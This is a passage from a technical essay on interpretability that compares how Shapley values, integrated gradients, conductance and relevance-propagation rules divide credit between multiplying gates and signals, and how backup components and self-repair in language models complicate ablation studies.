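Sun and Sundararajan recommend the second method, and the same advice would discourage averaging the attention weights of several heads before dividing the credit. The advice is sound for gates that work in parallel on different signals, but not for gates in series, where a finer division only reduces the signal's share.

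A defender of the Shapley value can argue, with some justification, that the fault lies in the researcher's choice of components and not in the formula. If different earlier heads supply a later head's query and key, it makes sense to treat the query and key separately, since a researcher may want to intervene on one without the other. But this only justifies dividing the model that way for that purpose, and doesn't make the resulting share comparable with one from a study that divides the model differently.

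### What efficiency rules out

With zero baselines, the gate and the signal each have a removal effect of 10, so two shares that sum to 10 cannot match both effects. This conflict does not depend on symmetry, since a rule that gave 10 to the gate and 0 to the signal would satisfy efficiency but still understate the effect of removing the signal. The removal effects of two components sum to the total credit only when their interaction is zero.

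Sun and Sundararajan see the same mismatch as an argument *for* efficiency. In their main example, a firm's spending is the amount it buys times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90.

| | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in spending if only this factor returned to its old value | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |
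| Shapley share of the increase | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 | 86 |

They find it hard to interpret numbers that sum to 130.5 when spending rose by only 86. This objection is right for their purpose, because they imagine the firm using the shares to apportion blame or set bonuses for its departments, and those shares need to add up to the total. A researcher studying a network seldom has a fixed sum to divide. Without the increase in the amount, spending would be 18 lower, and the share of 8.58 does not measure that effect.

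Defenders of the Shapley value can fairly answer that it was never meant to predict the result of a single intervention, and that its axioms hold for the game as specified. But a share of 5 for the gate is easy to misread as the amount the output would lose without it. Adding the gate changes the output by 10 if the other component is present and by 0 if it is absent.

In the cancelling case, either component alone produces 10 and the two together produce 0. Efficiency requires the shares to sum to zero and symmetry requires them to be equal, so both shares are 0, even though switching either component on or off always changes the output by 10.

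This case is another product, in which each component acts as a gate that reverses the other's effect. Let p be +1 when the first component is at baseline and −1 when it is active, and define q the same way for the second. The output is then 5 − 5pq. Each component's share is zero because the other's two values average to zero, as with the signal that changed sign.

Scores of 0 and 0 are defensible as a division of credit, but a researcher looking for components that control the output would overlook both. Chang and colleagues' rule gives 10 and 10, but a researcher could not tell from those scores that the components cancel each other when both are active.

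### Signals held back, and what a better baseline can repair

A closed gate can hide a signal entirely. Suppose the gate is 0 both on the prompt and at baseline, while the signal is 10 on the prompt and 0 at baseline. All four values of v are zero, so the gate and the signal are both null players and each gets a share of zero. None of the runs shows the signal's effect, even though the signal would add 10 to the output if the gate were open. This differs from the cancelling case, where the separate runs show that each component has an effect.

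A different baseline fixes this. If the gate is open on the baseline prompt and the signal's baseline stays at 0, the gate's share becomes ½ × (0 − 1) × 10 = −5 and the signal's becomes +5. If the signal is also 10 on the baseline prompt, the gate gets −10 and the signal 0, which correctly attributes the whole drop in output to the gate closing. But a researcher has to suspect that a signal is being held back before looking for a prompt that releases it.

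An open baseline also stops the signal's credit from depending on how many factors make up the gate. When every factor is at 1 on both prompts, the signal gets all 10 however many factors there are. When the gate is half open at baseline, splitting it from one component into two equal factors lowers the signal's share only from 7.5 to 7.36, compared with a drop from 5 to 3.33 when the baseline is closed.

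The interaction limits how far such repairs can go. For a product it is (g − g₀)(a − a₀), which is zero only if the gate or the signal has the same value on both prompts. Adding a component then has the same effect as removing it, so the Shapley value is correct for both, with no joint effect to split. This is the most informative comparison for a gate and its signal, but it tests only one of them. The gate gets 10 when only the gate changes, and the signal gets 10 when only the signal changes. No single baseline can give both results, because they sum to 20.

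When the gate and signal both differ from baseline, efficiency again conflicts with the removal effects, and the division depends on the two mixed runs, v(gate) and v(signal). If the gate and signal always switch on and off together in normal use, the model never enters either mixed state by itself. Kumar and colleagues object to attributions that depend on how a model behaves in such unfamiliar conditions. The objection matters less to a researcher who wants to know what an intervention would do, since an intervention creates the unfamiliar conditions deliberately. It applies fully if the aim is to explain how the model normally reaches its answer, because ordinary prompts supply only v(none) and v(both), which determine the total but not the shares.

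Attribution across a whole model adds a further problem, because every component must share one baseline prompt. That prompt may leave some gates open, close others and reverse the sign of some signals. Three gates may then each get a share of zero for different reasons: the first did not change between the prompts, the second has a signal whose values on the two prompts cancel out, and the third is closed on both prompts and blocks a large signal.

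## How do gradient methods split the credit for a product?

The Shapley value uses only the endpoints, while gradient methods also use the slope between them. A component's gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the component's activation changes. One forward pass and one backward pass give every component's gradient, which is why these methods are popular for models with hundreds of thousands of neurons. The methods differ in where they measure the gradient and how they handle two components that multiply, and both choices affect how much credit a gate gets.

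### Gradient times activation

The gradient score that takes the least computation multiplies a component's gradient by its activation or, if the baseline is not zero, by the activation's difference from the baseline. Suppose a gate of 1 multiplies a signal of 10, and both baselines are zero. The gate's gradient is the signal's value, 10, and the signal's gradient is the gate's value, 1. The gate scores 1 × 10 and the signal scores 10 × 1, so each gets credit for the whole output, and the scores total 20 instead of 10. With three factors, each would again get credit for the whole output, and the total would be three times the output.

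On a plain product, these scores equal the removal effects and are useful for measuring them, but anyone who reads them as shares counts the output twice. On a curved function, the scores can also be far from the removal effects. For example, a fully open gate barely responds to small changes in its input, so that input has a gradient near zero and gets almost no credit, even if closing the gate would reduce the output to zero.

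### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a way to attribute a prediction to a network's inputs. The method moves all the inputs together along a straight line from their baselines to their actual values and adds up the gradients on the way. The same formula works for internal components:

share of i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + t(x − x′)] dt

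Here F is the output, xᵢ is the component's activation, and xᵢ′ is its baseline. The variable t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual activations. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with an average over evenly spaced values of t.

The shares always sum to F(x) − F(x′). In each small step along the line, a component changes the output by its gradient times the distance it moves. Adding these changes over all components gives the output's change in that step, and adding over all steps gives the total change. This property, called completeness, is the gradient counterpart of efficiency. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to an attribution's size and sign.

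For a gate g and a signal a with zero baselines, the gradient of ga with respect to g is ta at time t, and it averages a/2 over the line. Integrated gradients therefore gives the gate and the signal ½ga each. With baselines g₀ and a₀, the average gradient is ½(a + a₀), so the gate gets ½(g − g₀)(a + a₀), which is exactly its Shapley value. So changing the baseline changes the integrated-gradients credit for a plain product in the same way as it changes the Shapley credit.

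The two methods split the credit differently when the output is more sensitive to one component than to the other, as in g × a², again with zero baselines.

| Method | Share of g | Share of a | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | ga² | 2ga² | 3ga² |
| Integrated gradients | ⅓ga² | ⅔ga² | ga² |
| Shapley value | ½ga² | ½ga² | ga² |

Integrated gradients gives a third of what gradient times activation gives, because both gradients grow as t² along the line and t² averages ⅓. For any product of powers, integrated gradients divides the gradient-times-activation score by the sum of the exponents. This keeps the 2-to-1 ratio, so it reflects the difference in steepness, which the Shapley value does not.

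### The link to cost sharing

Sundararajan and Najmi connect both ⅓ and ½ to the economic problem of dividing a joint cost among users whose demands can vary in size. If the baseline is zero, the activations correspond to the demands and the output corresponds to the cost. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline then matches the Shapley–Shubik rule, in which each user's whole demand arrives at once. Integrated gradients matches the Aumann–Shapley rule, in which all the demands grow together.

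The Aumann–Shapley rule is itself a Shapley value, for a game with much smaller players. Cut each component's journey from baseline to activation into m equal steps and treat every step as a separate player. For g × a², a step of g adds an amount proportional to (j/m)², where j is the number of a's steps already taken. In a random order, j is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. The steps of g therefore receive a total share of

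average of (j/m)² = (2m + 1)/(6m)

This share is ½ when m = 1, which is the ordinary Shapley value. It falls to 5/12 for two steps and 0.35 for ten, and approaches ⅓, the integrated gradients value, as the steps become very small. The Shapley value is closer to an ablation experiment, because both switch whole components. Integrated gradients is closer to an experiment that turns all the components up gradually together.

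The Shapley value is no longer unique once activations can vary continuously, because infinitely many methods then satisfy the same four axioms, as Sundararajan and Najmi point out. Completeness alone does not determine the split, since it holds along any smooth path from baseline to activations. If the signal rises as ta and the gate as t³g, the gate gets three quarters of the product. If the gate opens fully before the signal starts to rise, the signal gets everything. The straight line is a good default because it treats the components alike, since at every point each has covered the same fraction of its distance. But this symmetry is not evidence of how the network works, and Sarpong and Commey are right to ask that studies report the path they used.

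### Before or after the activation function

A gate's value is usually a curved function of an earlier number z, such as the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which is always between 0 and 1. A researcher can treat either z or σ(z) as the component. Suppose the gate multiplies a number a, with z = 4, a = 10, and baselines of 0 for both. Going from the baselines to these values raises σ(z) from 0.5 to 0.982 and the product σ(z) × a from 0 to 9.82.

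| Method | Gate's component | Gate's share | Signal's share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | z | 1.51 | 8.31 | 9.82 |
| Integrated gradients | σ(z) | 2.41 | 7.41 | 9.82 |
| Shapley value | either | 2.41 | 7.41 | 9.82 |
| Gradient times activation | z | 0.71 | 9.82 | 10.53 |

The gap between 1.51 and 2.41 comes from the sigmoid's curve. As z rises steadily, the gate completes half of its opening in the first 26 per cent of the path. The signal has reached only 2.6 by then, so most of the gate's movement happens while the signal is weak. If σ(z) is the component instead, the gate opens at a constant rate and more of its opening coincides with a strong signal.

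The effect grows with z. At z = 8 the output is 10.00, slightly higher than before, but the gate's share falls to 0.86 with z as the component and rises to 2.50 with σ(z). A researcher using z could conclude that the gate matters less on a prompt that opens it further.

The axioms do not determine whether to use z or g = σ(z) as the variable. Implementation invariance requires attributions to depend only on the function, not on the code that computes it, but here the researcher is choosing between two functions, σ(z) × a and g × a. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom et al., 2022) also discusses affine scale invariance, which keeps attributions the same if someone shifts or stretches a variable and adjusts the model to match. This covers a change of units but not a sigmoid, which is nonlinear. The choice does not affect the Shapley value, which uses only each variable's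 values at the two ends of the path, because these give the same products with z or σ(z).

### Following credit through hidden neurons

Conductance is another way round the problem. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define a hidden neuron's conductance as the amount of attribution that flows through it from the inputs. The network's inputs move along a straight line, and the hidden activations go wherever the inputs take them. For a neuron with activation y,

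conductance of y = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dt = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(dy/dt) dt

The sum runs over the inputs, and the two forms are equal by the chain rule. Lundstrom and colleagues split the network into two functions, G(H(x)), where H computes the hidden activations and G turns them into the output. A straight line in x generally becomes a curve in H(x), and conductance integrates the gradients of G along that curve. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) also derives this equivalence between conductance and path integrated gradients. The conductances of a layer sum to F(x) − F(x′) if the input affects the output only through that layer.

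Suppose the inputs make z and a rise steadily together in the sigmoid example. The gate's conductance is then 1.51 whether we measure it at z or at σ(z), because both measurements follow the same curve. But the gate's share now depends on when it opens as the input moves from the baseline to its actual value. If a gate's output rises as t² to 1 while its signal rises steadily to 10, its conductance is 6.67. If the gate's output also rises steadily, its conductance is 5.

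Conductance can also detect a gate that is closed at both ends of the path. Suppose the gate follows 4t(1 − t), opening fully at the halfway point and then closing, while the signal rises steadily to 10. Conductance gives the gate −6.67 and the signal +6.67, while the Shapley value gives both zero, as in the earlier case of the closed gate. But conductance relies here on half-strength inputs that the model never receives in normal use. There is usually no word halfway between a zero embedding and the embedding for "Paris", so we may learn little about how the model handles text from a gate that opens there.

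### Where real networks multiply

A gated MLP block with the SwiGLU design computes

MLP(x) = W_down [SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)]

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each neuron is the product of a gate, SiLU(W_gate x), and a signal, the corresponding entry of W_up x, which researchers call the up-projection. The matrix W_down writes the results into the residual stream. SiLU itself contains another product, since SiLU(z) = z × σ(z).

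Attention heads multiply attention weights by values. State-space models, an alternative to transformers, multiply at every step through the text. In Mamba, the best-known family of these models, a running state h carries information from one token to the next:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and yₜ = Cₜhₜ

In Mamba, Aₜ sets how much of the old state is kept, Bₜ sets how much of the new token enters the state, and Cₜ sets what the model reads out. All three depend on the input. Mamba then multiplies the result by another input-dependent gate.

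Some studies avoid splitting these products by scoring one factor at a time. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, looked for the neurons in Llama-2-7B that hold the knowledge needed for a given question. They adapted a method that raises a single neuron from 0 to its actual value and integrates the gradient of the right answer's probability along the way. Since only one neuron changes, completeness means that its score before normalisation equals the effect of setting it to zero, apart from the error from using a finite number of steps. If a neuron's gate and signal were each scored this way, each would get the full effect.

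Chen, Dejl and Toni chose the up-projection over the gate because it identified better neurons in their tests. Their gate is the output of SiLU, and it affects the model only through its product with the up-projection. Scaling either factor from zero to its actual value produces the same series of products, so the two scores should be identical at every step. The difference they saw must have come from something else, such as reading the gate before its activation function.

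### Rules for passing credit back through a gate

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes credit back one layer at a time, usually to the input words or pixels. Each type of layer has its own rule, and the rules are supposed to conserve the total credit. When a layer multiplies two factors, their credits must therefore add up to the credit of the product, but conservation doesn't determine how much each factor gets.

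Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, began with the basic form of LRP, which is equivalent to gradient times input, and looked for the places in Mamba where it fails to conserve credit. One is the final gate, where the output is y = z_A × z_B. Here z_A is the result of the state-space layer and z_B is the gate, and both depend on the same input x. After some simplification, each is proportional to x, so y is proportional to x². The gradient of y times x is then 2y, which is the doubling described above. Their remedy is to hold half of the product constant when computing gradients:

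y = ½(z_A × z_B) + ½[z_A × z_B, held constant]

The value of y stays the same, but its gradient halves. Each factor passes on half of the credit, as it would under integrated gradients with zero baselines.

A simpler remedy is to detach the gate, treating z_B as a constant during the backward pass, so that the signal gets all the credit. Researchers had earlier adopted this signal-take-all rule for LSTMs, an older type of network that uses gates to control its memory, on the grounds that the content comes from the signal. This reasoning fits a gate that behaves like a volume control, but is less convincing if the gate opens only when the network detects a particular word, because that word then gets no credit for opening it.

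Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the two rules on a film-review task and an image task. They deleted parts of each input in order of relevance score, once from most to least relevant and once from least to most, and measured how much the fall in the model's logit differed between the two orders. A larger difference means the scores ranked the parts better.

| Treatment of the final gate | Film reviews | Images |
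|---|---|---|
| No correction (credit doubles) | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate detached | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Half each | 1.978 | 4.715 |

Detaching the gate removes the doubling but ranks the inputs worse than leaving the gradient unmodified, so conservation alone cannot explain why the half rule is better. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that the half rule better preserves the gradient's direction, and the figures fit this explanation. Halving a block's gradient leaves the relative credit of its inputs unchanged, whereas detaching the gate discards everything that reached the output through the gate.

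The same method makes the opposite choice inside the state-space layer, where it holds Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ constant, which gives all the credit to the signal. Dropping that rule reduced the scores to 0.577 and 0.144, a much larger loss than any change to the final gate caused. So neither convention is best for every gate in Mamba. Because these tests score input words and image patches, they do not show that half is the right share for the gate as a component.

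Like Deep SHAP, relevance rules can give results that depend on how the network arranges a calculation. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* notes that LRP violates implementation invariance. For a product of three factors, the half rule gives the same uneven shares as Deep SHAP, whereas integrated gradients from zero baselines gives each factor a third.

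### Adjustable splits

The same question arises in attention, where there are more parts to share the credit among. AttnLRP, a 2024 method for transformers, uses rules for the softmax and for the products in attention, so credit can reach the queries and keys as well as the values. A variant called CP-LRP detaches the attention pattern and sends all the credit through the values, as Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) explain in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. Their own method gives the query, key and value a third of the credit each.

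*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) makes the split an adjustable setting. The values and up-projections form the content pathway, and the queries, keys and MLP gates form the control pathway. The researcher can choose any weights for the two pathways that sum to 1. By default, each pathway gets half, so the query and key get a quarter each. The value in an attention head therefore gets half the credit, compared with a third under the method of Chen, Plaat and van Stein. Grouping has the same effect on the Shapley value.

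Jantsch and colleagues tried different ways of splitting the credit between content and control on a set of factual prompts, and the best split depended on what they were scoring. Giving content 50 to 70 per cent of the credit worked best for finding the input words that mattered most, but about 20 per cent worked best for finding the most important attention heads and neurons. They use 50 per cent as a compromise.

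This is good evidence against any universal split between gate and signal. If half were the correct share, we would expect it to do well at both tasks, and we would not expect the best setting to change so much between words and heads. A defender of the half rule could again reply that shares are not meant to predict the effect of deleting things, but then the main argument for giving each factor half is symmetry.

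### Freezing the gate and the signal separately

An experiment can also intervene on each factor in turn. Vicidomini (2026) did this in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, which studies how small language models represent whether a statement is true. The study used pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" to find a direction in the residual stream that separates true statements from false ones. This direction is easiest to read in the middle layers. The MLP blocks in the layers just after that make it harder to read, and Vicidomini wanted to know whether their gates or their signals were responsible.

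For a neuron with gate g and signal u, the difference between the true and the false statement splits exactly into two terms:

g_true u_true − g_false u_false = (g_true − g_false) × ū + ḡ × (u_true − u_false)

Here ḡ and ū are the averages over the pair. Vicidomini calls the two terms the gate term and the value term. They are the Shapley values of the gate and the signal with the false statement as the baseline, and integrated gradients would give the same values.

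The experiment then replaced either the gates or the signals in three layers with their averages over the pair, so that the replaced factor was the same for the true statement and the false one. It measured the change in AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen false one.

| Model | Gain from freezing the gate | Gain from freezing the signal |
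|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.040 | 0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.008 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.028 | 0.123 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.056 | 0.122 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.045 | 0.114 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.032 | 0.068 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.113 | 0.103 |

Freezing the signal restored more of the separation in six of the seven models. It restored less in TinyLlama, although Vicidomini summarizes the table as showing a larger gain from the signal in every model. TinyLlama's gap of 0.010 is well within the sampling error, which Vicidomini puts at about 0.022 for a single AUC. The pattern is fairly convincing for models of this size, but the evidence comes from one independent researcher and one kind of statement.

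The experiment measures only differences within a pair of statements, so it cannot detect a gate that is equally open for both. It therefore does not show that the gates matter less to the model in general.

The choice between z and σ(z) arises again here and matters more. Vicidomini froze the gates after their activation function, and reports that freezing them before it reverses the sign of the result. Freezing a gate's input at the average of two inputs does not set its output to the average of the two corresponding outputs.

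### What frozen attention leaves out

If a researcher fixes the attention weights as they were on a prompt, a head's output becomes a plain weighted sum of the value vectors it reads. Credit for that output can then be divided among earlier components with no interaction to split. Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace how learned features influence one another and the answer on a single prompt, and these graphs hold attention patterns fixed in this way. Their shares add up only if the model's attention stays as it was on that prompt.

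Holding attention weights fixed can hide the effect of the components that set them. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to "Mary" and 0.1 to "Bob". Copying "Mary" at full weight would add 10 to the logit difference, and copying "Bob" would subtract 10, so the head contributes 9 − 1 = 8. With the weights fixed, the components that supplied Mary's name get 9 and those that supplied Bob's get −1. Now suppose an earlier head makes this head attend more to "Mary", and without it both weights would be 0.5. Removing the earlier head would reduce the contribution from 8 to 0, but the earlier head gets no credit for its effect on the weights.

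Real models contain links of this kind. When GPT-2 small completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary and Bob, heads that suppress the repeated name act on the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. Earlier patching experiments had established this link, and Chen, Plaat and van Stein looked for it over 100 prompts by tracing credit back from the copying heads. The suppressing heads appeared every time along the query branch, with a median rank of first among the earlier heads, and in 48 per cent of cases along the key branch, with a median rank of tenth. A method that passes credit only through the values would miss the link.

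Later work by Anthropic restores the missing part by explaining the attention scores themselves. Before the softmax, a score is the dot product of a query and a key. Each of these is a sum of parts that earlier components wrote, so the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (query part i) · (key part j)

Anthropic's query-key attribution reports these terms for pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to, so it doesn't need a half rule. Suppose a score of 6 consists of 5 from the first query part with the first key part, and 1 from the first query part with the second key part. Adding up the terms by query part credits the query side with all 6, and adding them up by key part credits the key side with the same 6, so the total is doubled again. Listing the two pairs as 5 and 1 counts each term once and shows which parts interact.

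The pair terms add up to the attention score but not to the logit difference, because the softmax lies between the two. If a head chooses between two positions, and the 6 is the amount by which the score for "Mary" exceeds the score for "Bob", the head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.998. Removing the pair worth 1 lowers that weight only to 0.993. If the pair worth 5 is already missing, removing the same pair lowers the weight from 0.731 to 0.5.

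## What share should a backup component get?

The pair worth 1 had much more effect once the pair worth 5 was missing. Backup components are the extreme case, with little or no effect unless another component is missing. When either A or B is enough on its own, removing them one at a time gives each a score of 0, while the Shapley value gives each 5.

If any one of n interchangeable components can produce the full 10, only the first to join adds anything. Each component comes first in 1/n of the orders, so each gets 10/n.

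Redundancy therefore dilutes credit. Suppose A adds 10 to the logit difference and an independent component C adds 6. If the network contained a redundant copy of A, then A and its copy would get 5 each, and C would rank first with 6. Disabling both copies would still lower the logit difference by 10. With ten interchangeable components in place of A, each would get 1, and a researcher who ignored every share below 2 would miss the mechanism. Treating the copies as one component gives that component the full 10, but the researcher has to know that they are copies.

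An exact duplicate of an attention head would not normally behave this way. The residual stream adds the heads' outputs, so two heads that each write 10 contribute 20. Something has to stop the second 10 from counting, and this can happen in two different ways.

### Overdetermination and preemption

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would break it. If both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment, the breaking is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock gets there first, her throw preempts Billy's.

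Both cases are easy to build in a network. For overdetermination, let A and B each write 10 to a later component whose output levels off at 10. For preemption, let A write 10, and let B, in a later layer, write 10 only if A's output is missing.

| | A writes | B writes | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Preemption | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

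The values of v are the same in both rows because a kept component computes its activation from whatever input now reaches it, so B switches on when A is at baseline. In both rows, each component adds 10 if the other is absent and 0 if the other is present, so symmetry requires equal shares. B therefore gets 5 in the preemption case, although it wrote nothing on this prompt and A produced the whole effect. Dropping symmetry would not help, because any rule that uses only v must assign the same shares in both rows.

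Mueller criticizes the practice of removing one component at a time. This practice follows the philosopher David Lewis's counterfactual account, in which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without the cause. By that test, an overdetermined output depends on neither component, so a search by single removals finds neither. In preemption, Mueller expects the search to find A but not its backup, B. This is right if B only partly replaces A, but if B replaces A fully, the search misses A too.

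Preemption is easier to uncover, since a researcher who has found A can remove it and search again. With overdetermination, there is no first component to start from, so the researcher may have to test sets of components. One objection is that networks are continuous, so a redundant component should still have some small effect. Mueller replies that the effect can be tiny where a function levels off, and that researchers usually discard effects below a cut-off. The components missed may also be a biased sample, if networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others.

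This is a strong argument against relying on single removals, but a much weaker one against the Shapley value, which also measures the effect of adding each component when the others are missing. Mueller similarly recommends switching components on where they are normally off, as well as removing them. In 2024 Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where the effects of components that promote the same answer usually add up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues think overdetermination and preemption are both likely to be frequent, but they infer this from how common redundancy is. There is more direct evidence for something like preemption.

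### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how a language model responds to the loss of an entire attention layer. They used a 32-layer model, Chinchilla 7B, and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. The experiment had three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record how much each layer directly adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer.
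2. Replace one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, using 15 replacements in turn.
3. Record the direct contributions of the later layers again.

If the later layers did not respond to the removal, the logit would fall by the removed layer's direct contribution. If they relied on the removed layer, we would expect a larger drop. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution. In one example, the researchers removed attention layer 18 and the contribution of attention layer 20 grew. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP blocks, which had been lowering the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less after the removal.

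In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Compensation tracked the removed contribution most closely at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92 per cent of the variance. At every layer after the thirteenth, compensation was incomplete on average. Chinchilla 7B learned to compensate without dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Earlier researchers had suspected that such backups come from dropout.

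McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two responses with small formulas in which the compensation is complete. The following example shows how each response affects the shares when compensation is 70 per cent. A writes 10, and B is either a reserve, which writes 7 if A is missing and 0 otherwise, or an eraser, which cancels 70 per cent of whatever A writes.

| B's role | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(both) | A's share | B's share |
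|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 0 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Eraser | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 6.5 | −3.5 |

Removing A lowers the output by 3 in both rows, and the interaction is −7 in both. Only B's share changes sign. This counts in favour of the Shapley value, since measurements on A alone could not distinguish a reserve from an eraser. A's share of 6.5 is harder to use because it is halfway between what A writes and how much the output falls when A is removed.

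### Repair without a backup

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) looked for the same behaviour on ordinary text by removing single attention heads from Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. It defines self-repair as the part of a head's direct contribution that the output keeps after the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

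The effect also appeared in last-layer heads, including some with no later component that could compensate. Layer normalisation explains this, because it divides the final stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the remaining contributions are scaled up. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 20, the head supplies 1 of this, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2 per cent. The logit becomes 19 × 1.02 = 19.38, a fall of 0.62 instead of 1.

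The value function v now contains a small negative interaction between the head and every other component that supports the answer, so the Shapley value treats them all as partial substitutes, even though none of them has taken over the head's function here.

The choice of baseline affects how often removing a head reduces the normalisation factor. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The factor fell on 91 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with output from other text, on 99 per cent with mean ablation, and on all of them with zero ablation.

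They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers. They regard this figure, which they calculated after limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100 per cent, as a rough indication. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the 30 per cent as a share of the self-repair, which would usually be a smaller amount.

Two later studies suggest that normalisation is a minor factor in the cases they examined. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, held normalisation fixed in GPT-2 small, and the known backup heads kept about 80 per cent of the growth in their effect. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the response to normalisation in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These percentages are not directly comparable with Rushing and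 Nanda's, because both studies measured the response of selected components, not the repair of the whole output.

### Does a backup switch on, or stop holding back?

Gong and colleagues treat backups as dormant components that become active when other components are removed. They prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model, with the same activation, the same gradient and the same removal effect of zero. Their method therefore removes a known set of components and then ranks the others by how much their removal effects have grown. When either A or B suffices, B's removal effect grows from 0 to 10 once A is removed. This growth is the pair's interaction with the sign reversed.

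The method identified GPT-2 small's documented backup heads far better than any score from the intact model, but its results elsewhere were weaker. Gong and colleagues compared its rankings with a separate measure of repair. For that measure, they removed the main components, froze one other head at its intact output and recorded the further loss. The two rankings agreed in direction in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12.

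Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backup components switch on only when the main signal is lost. In their models, which judged whether statements were true or false, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons gradually from their actual values towards their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer, rather than simply removing them. A component that switched on only when the signal was lost would stay flat at first and then rise. But 68 of the 81 other neurons and directions they tested changed roughly in a straight line, and 52 of those moved against the main neurons. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the values at settings in between with a typical error of 9 per cent of each component's range.

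On this account, a typical compensating component already opposes the right verdict in the intact model, and ablation only reduces that opposition. The evidence for a gradual response is good, but it comes from one task, and the researchers chose the components because their weights linked them to words such as "true" and "wrong".

A reserve's output can also follow a straight line. If B writes 7 − 0.7 × (what A writes), it writes 0 when A writes 10 and 7 when A is missing, which matches the reserve's row in the table. The eraser follows the same line without the constant 7. Ordinary ablation cannot distinguish this gradual reserve from one that switches on suddenly, because it measures only the two ends of the line. The slope alone doesn't determine whether B's Shapley value is positive or negative. With this slope, the value is the constant minus 3.5, which gives 3.5 for the reserve and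 −3.5 for the eraser.

Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight similarly broadly, as any component whose contribution rises as the main signal weakens, even one that was already helping. They report that seven heads in GPT-2 small are counterweights. This is consistent with Gong and colleagues' finding that the model's backup heads help a little when it is intact and about three times as much after the main heads are removed.

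Both kinds of response can occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Retrieval heads fetch information from earlier in the text. As they were removed, the backup heads contributed more, while other heads that had been suppressing copied words did so less and less. By the tenth removal, this suppression had almost disappeared.

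Components also often oppose each other when none has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of successive layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this kind of correction cannot explain its backup heads.

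### What could happen and what did happen

A defender of the Shapley value can accept that a dormant backup did nothing on this prompt and still defend its share of 5, because the share describes what the component can do across many states of the network. Suppose the other components fail independently, all with the same probability, and we average over every probability from 0 to 1. B's average contribution is then exactly its Shapley value. B adds 10 if A has failed and nothing otherwise, and A fails half the time on average, so B's share is 5.

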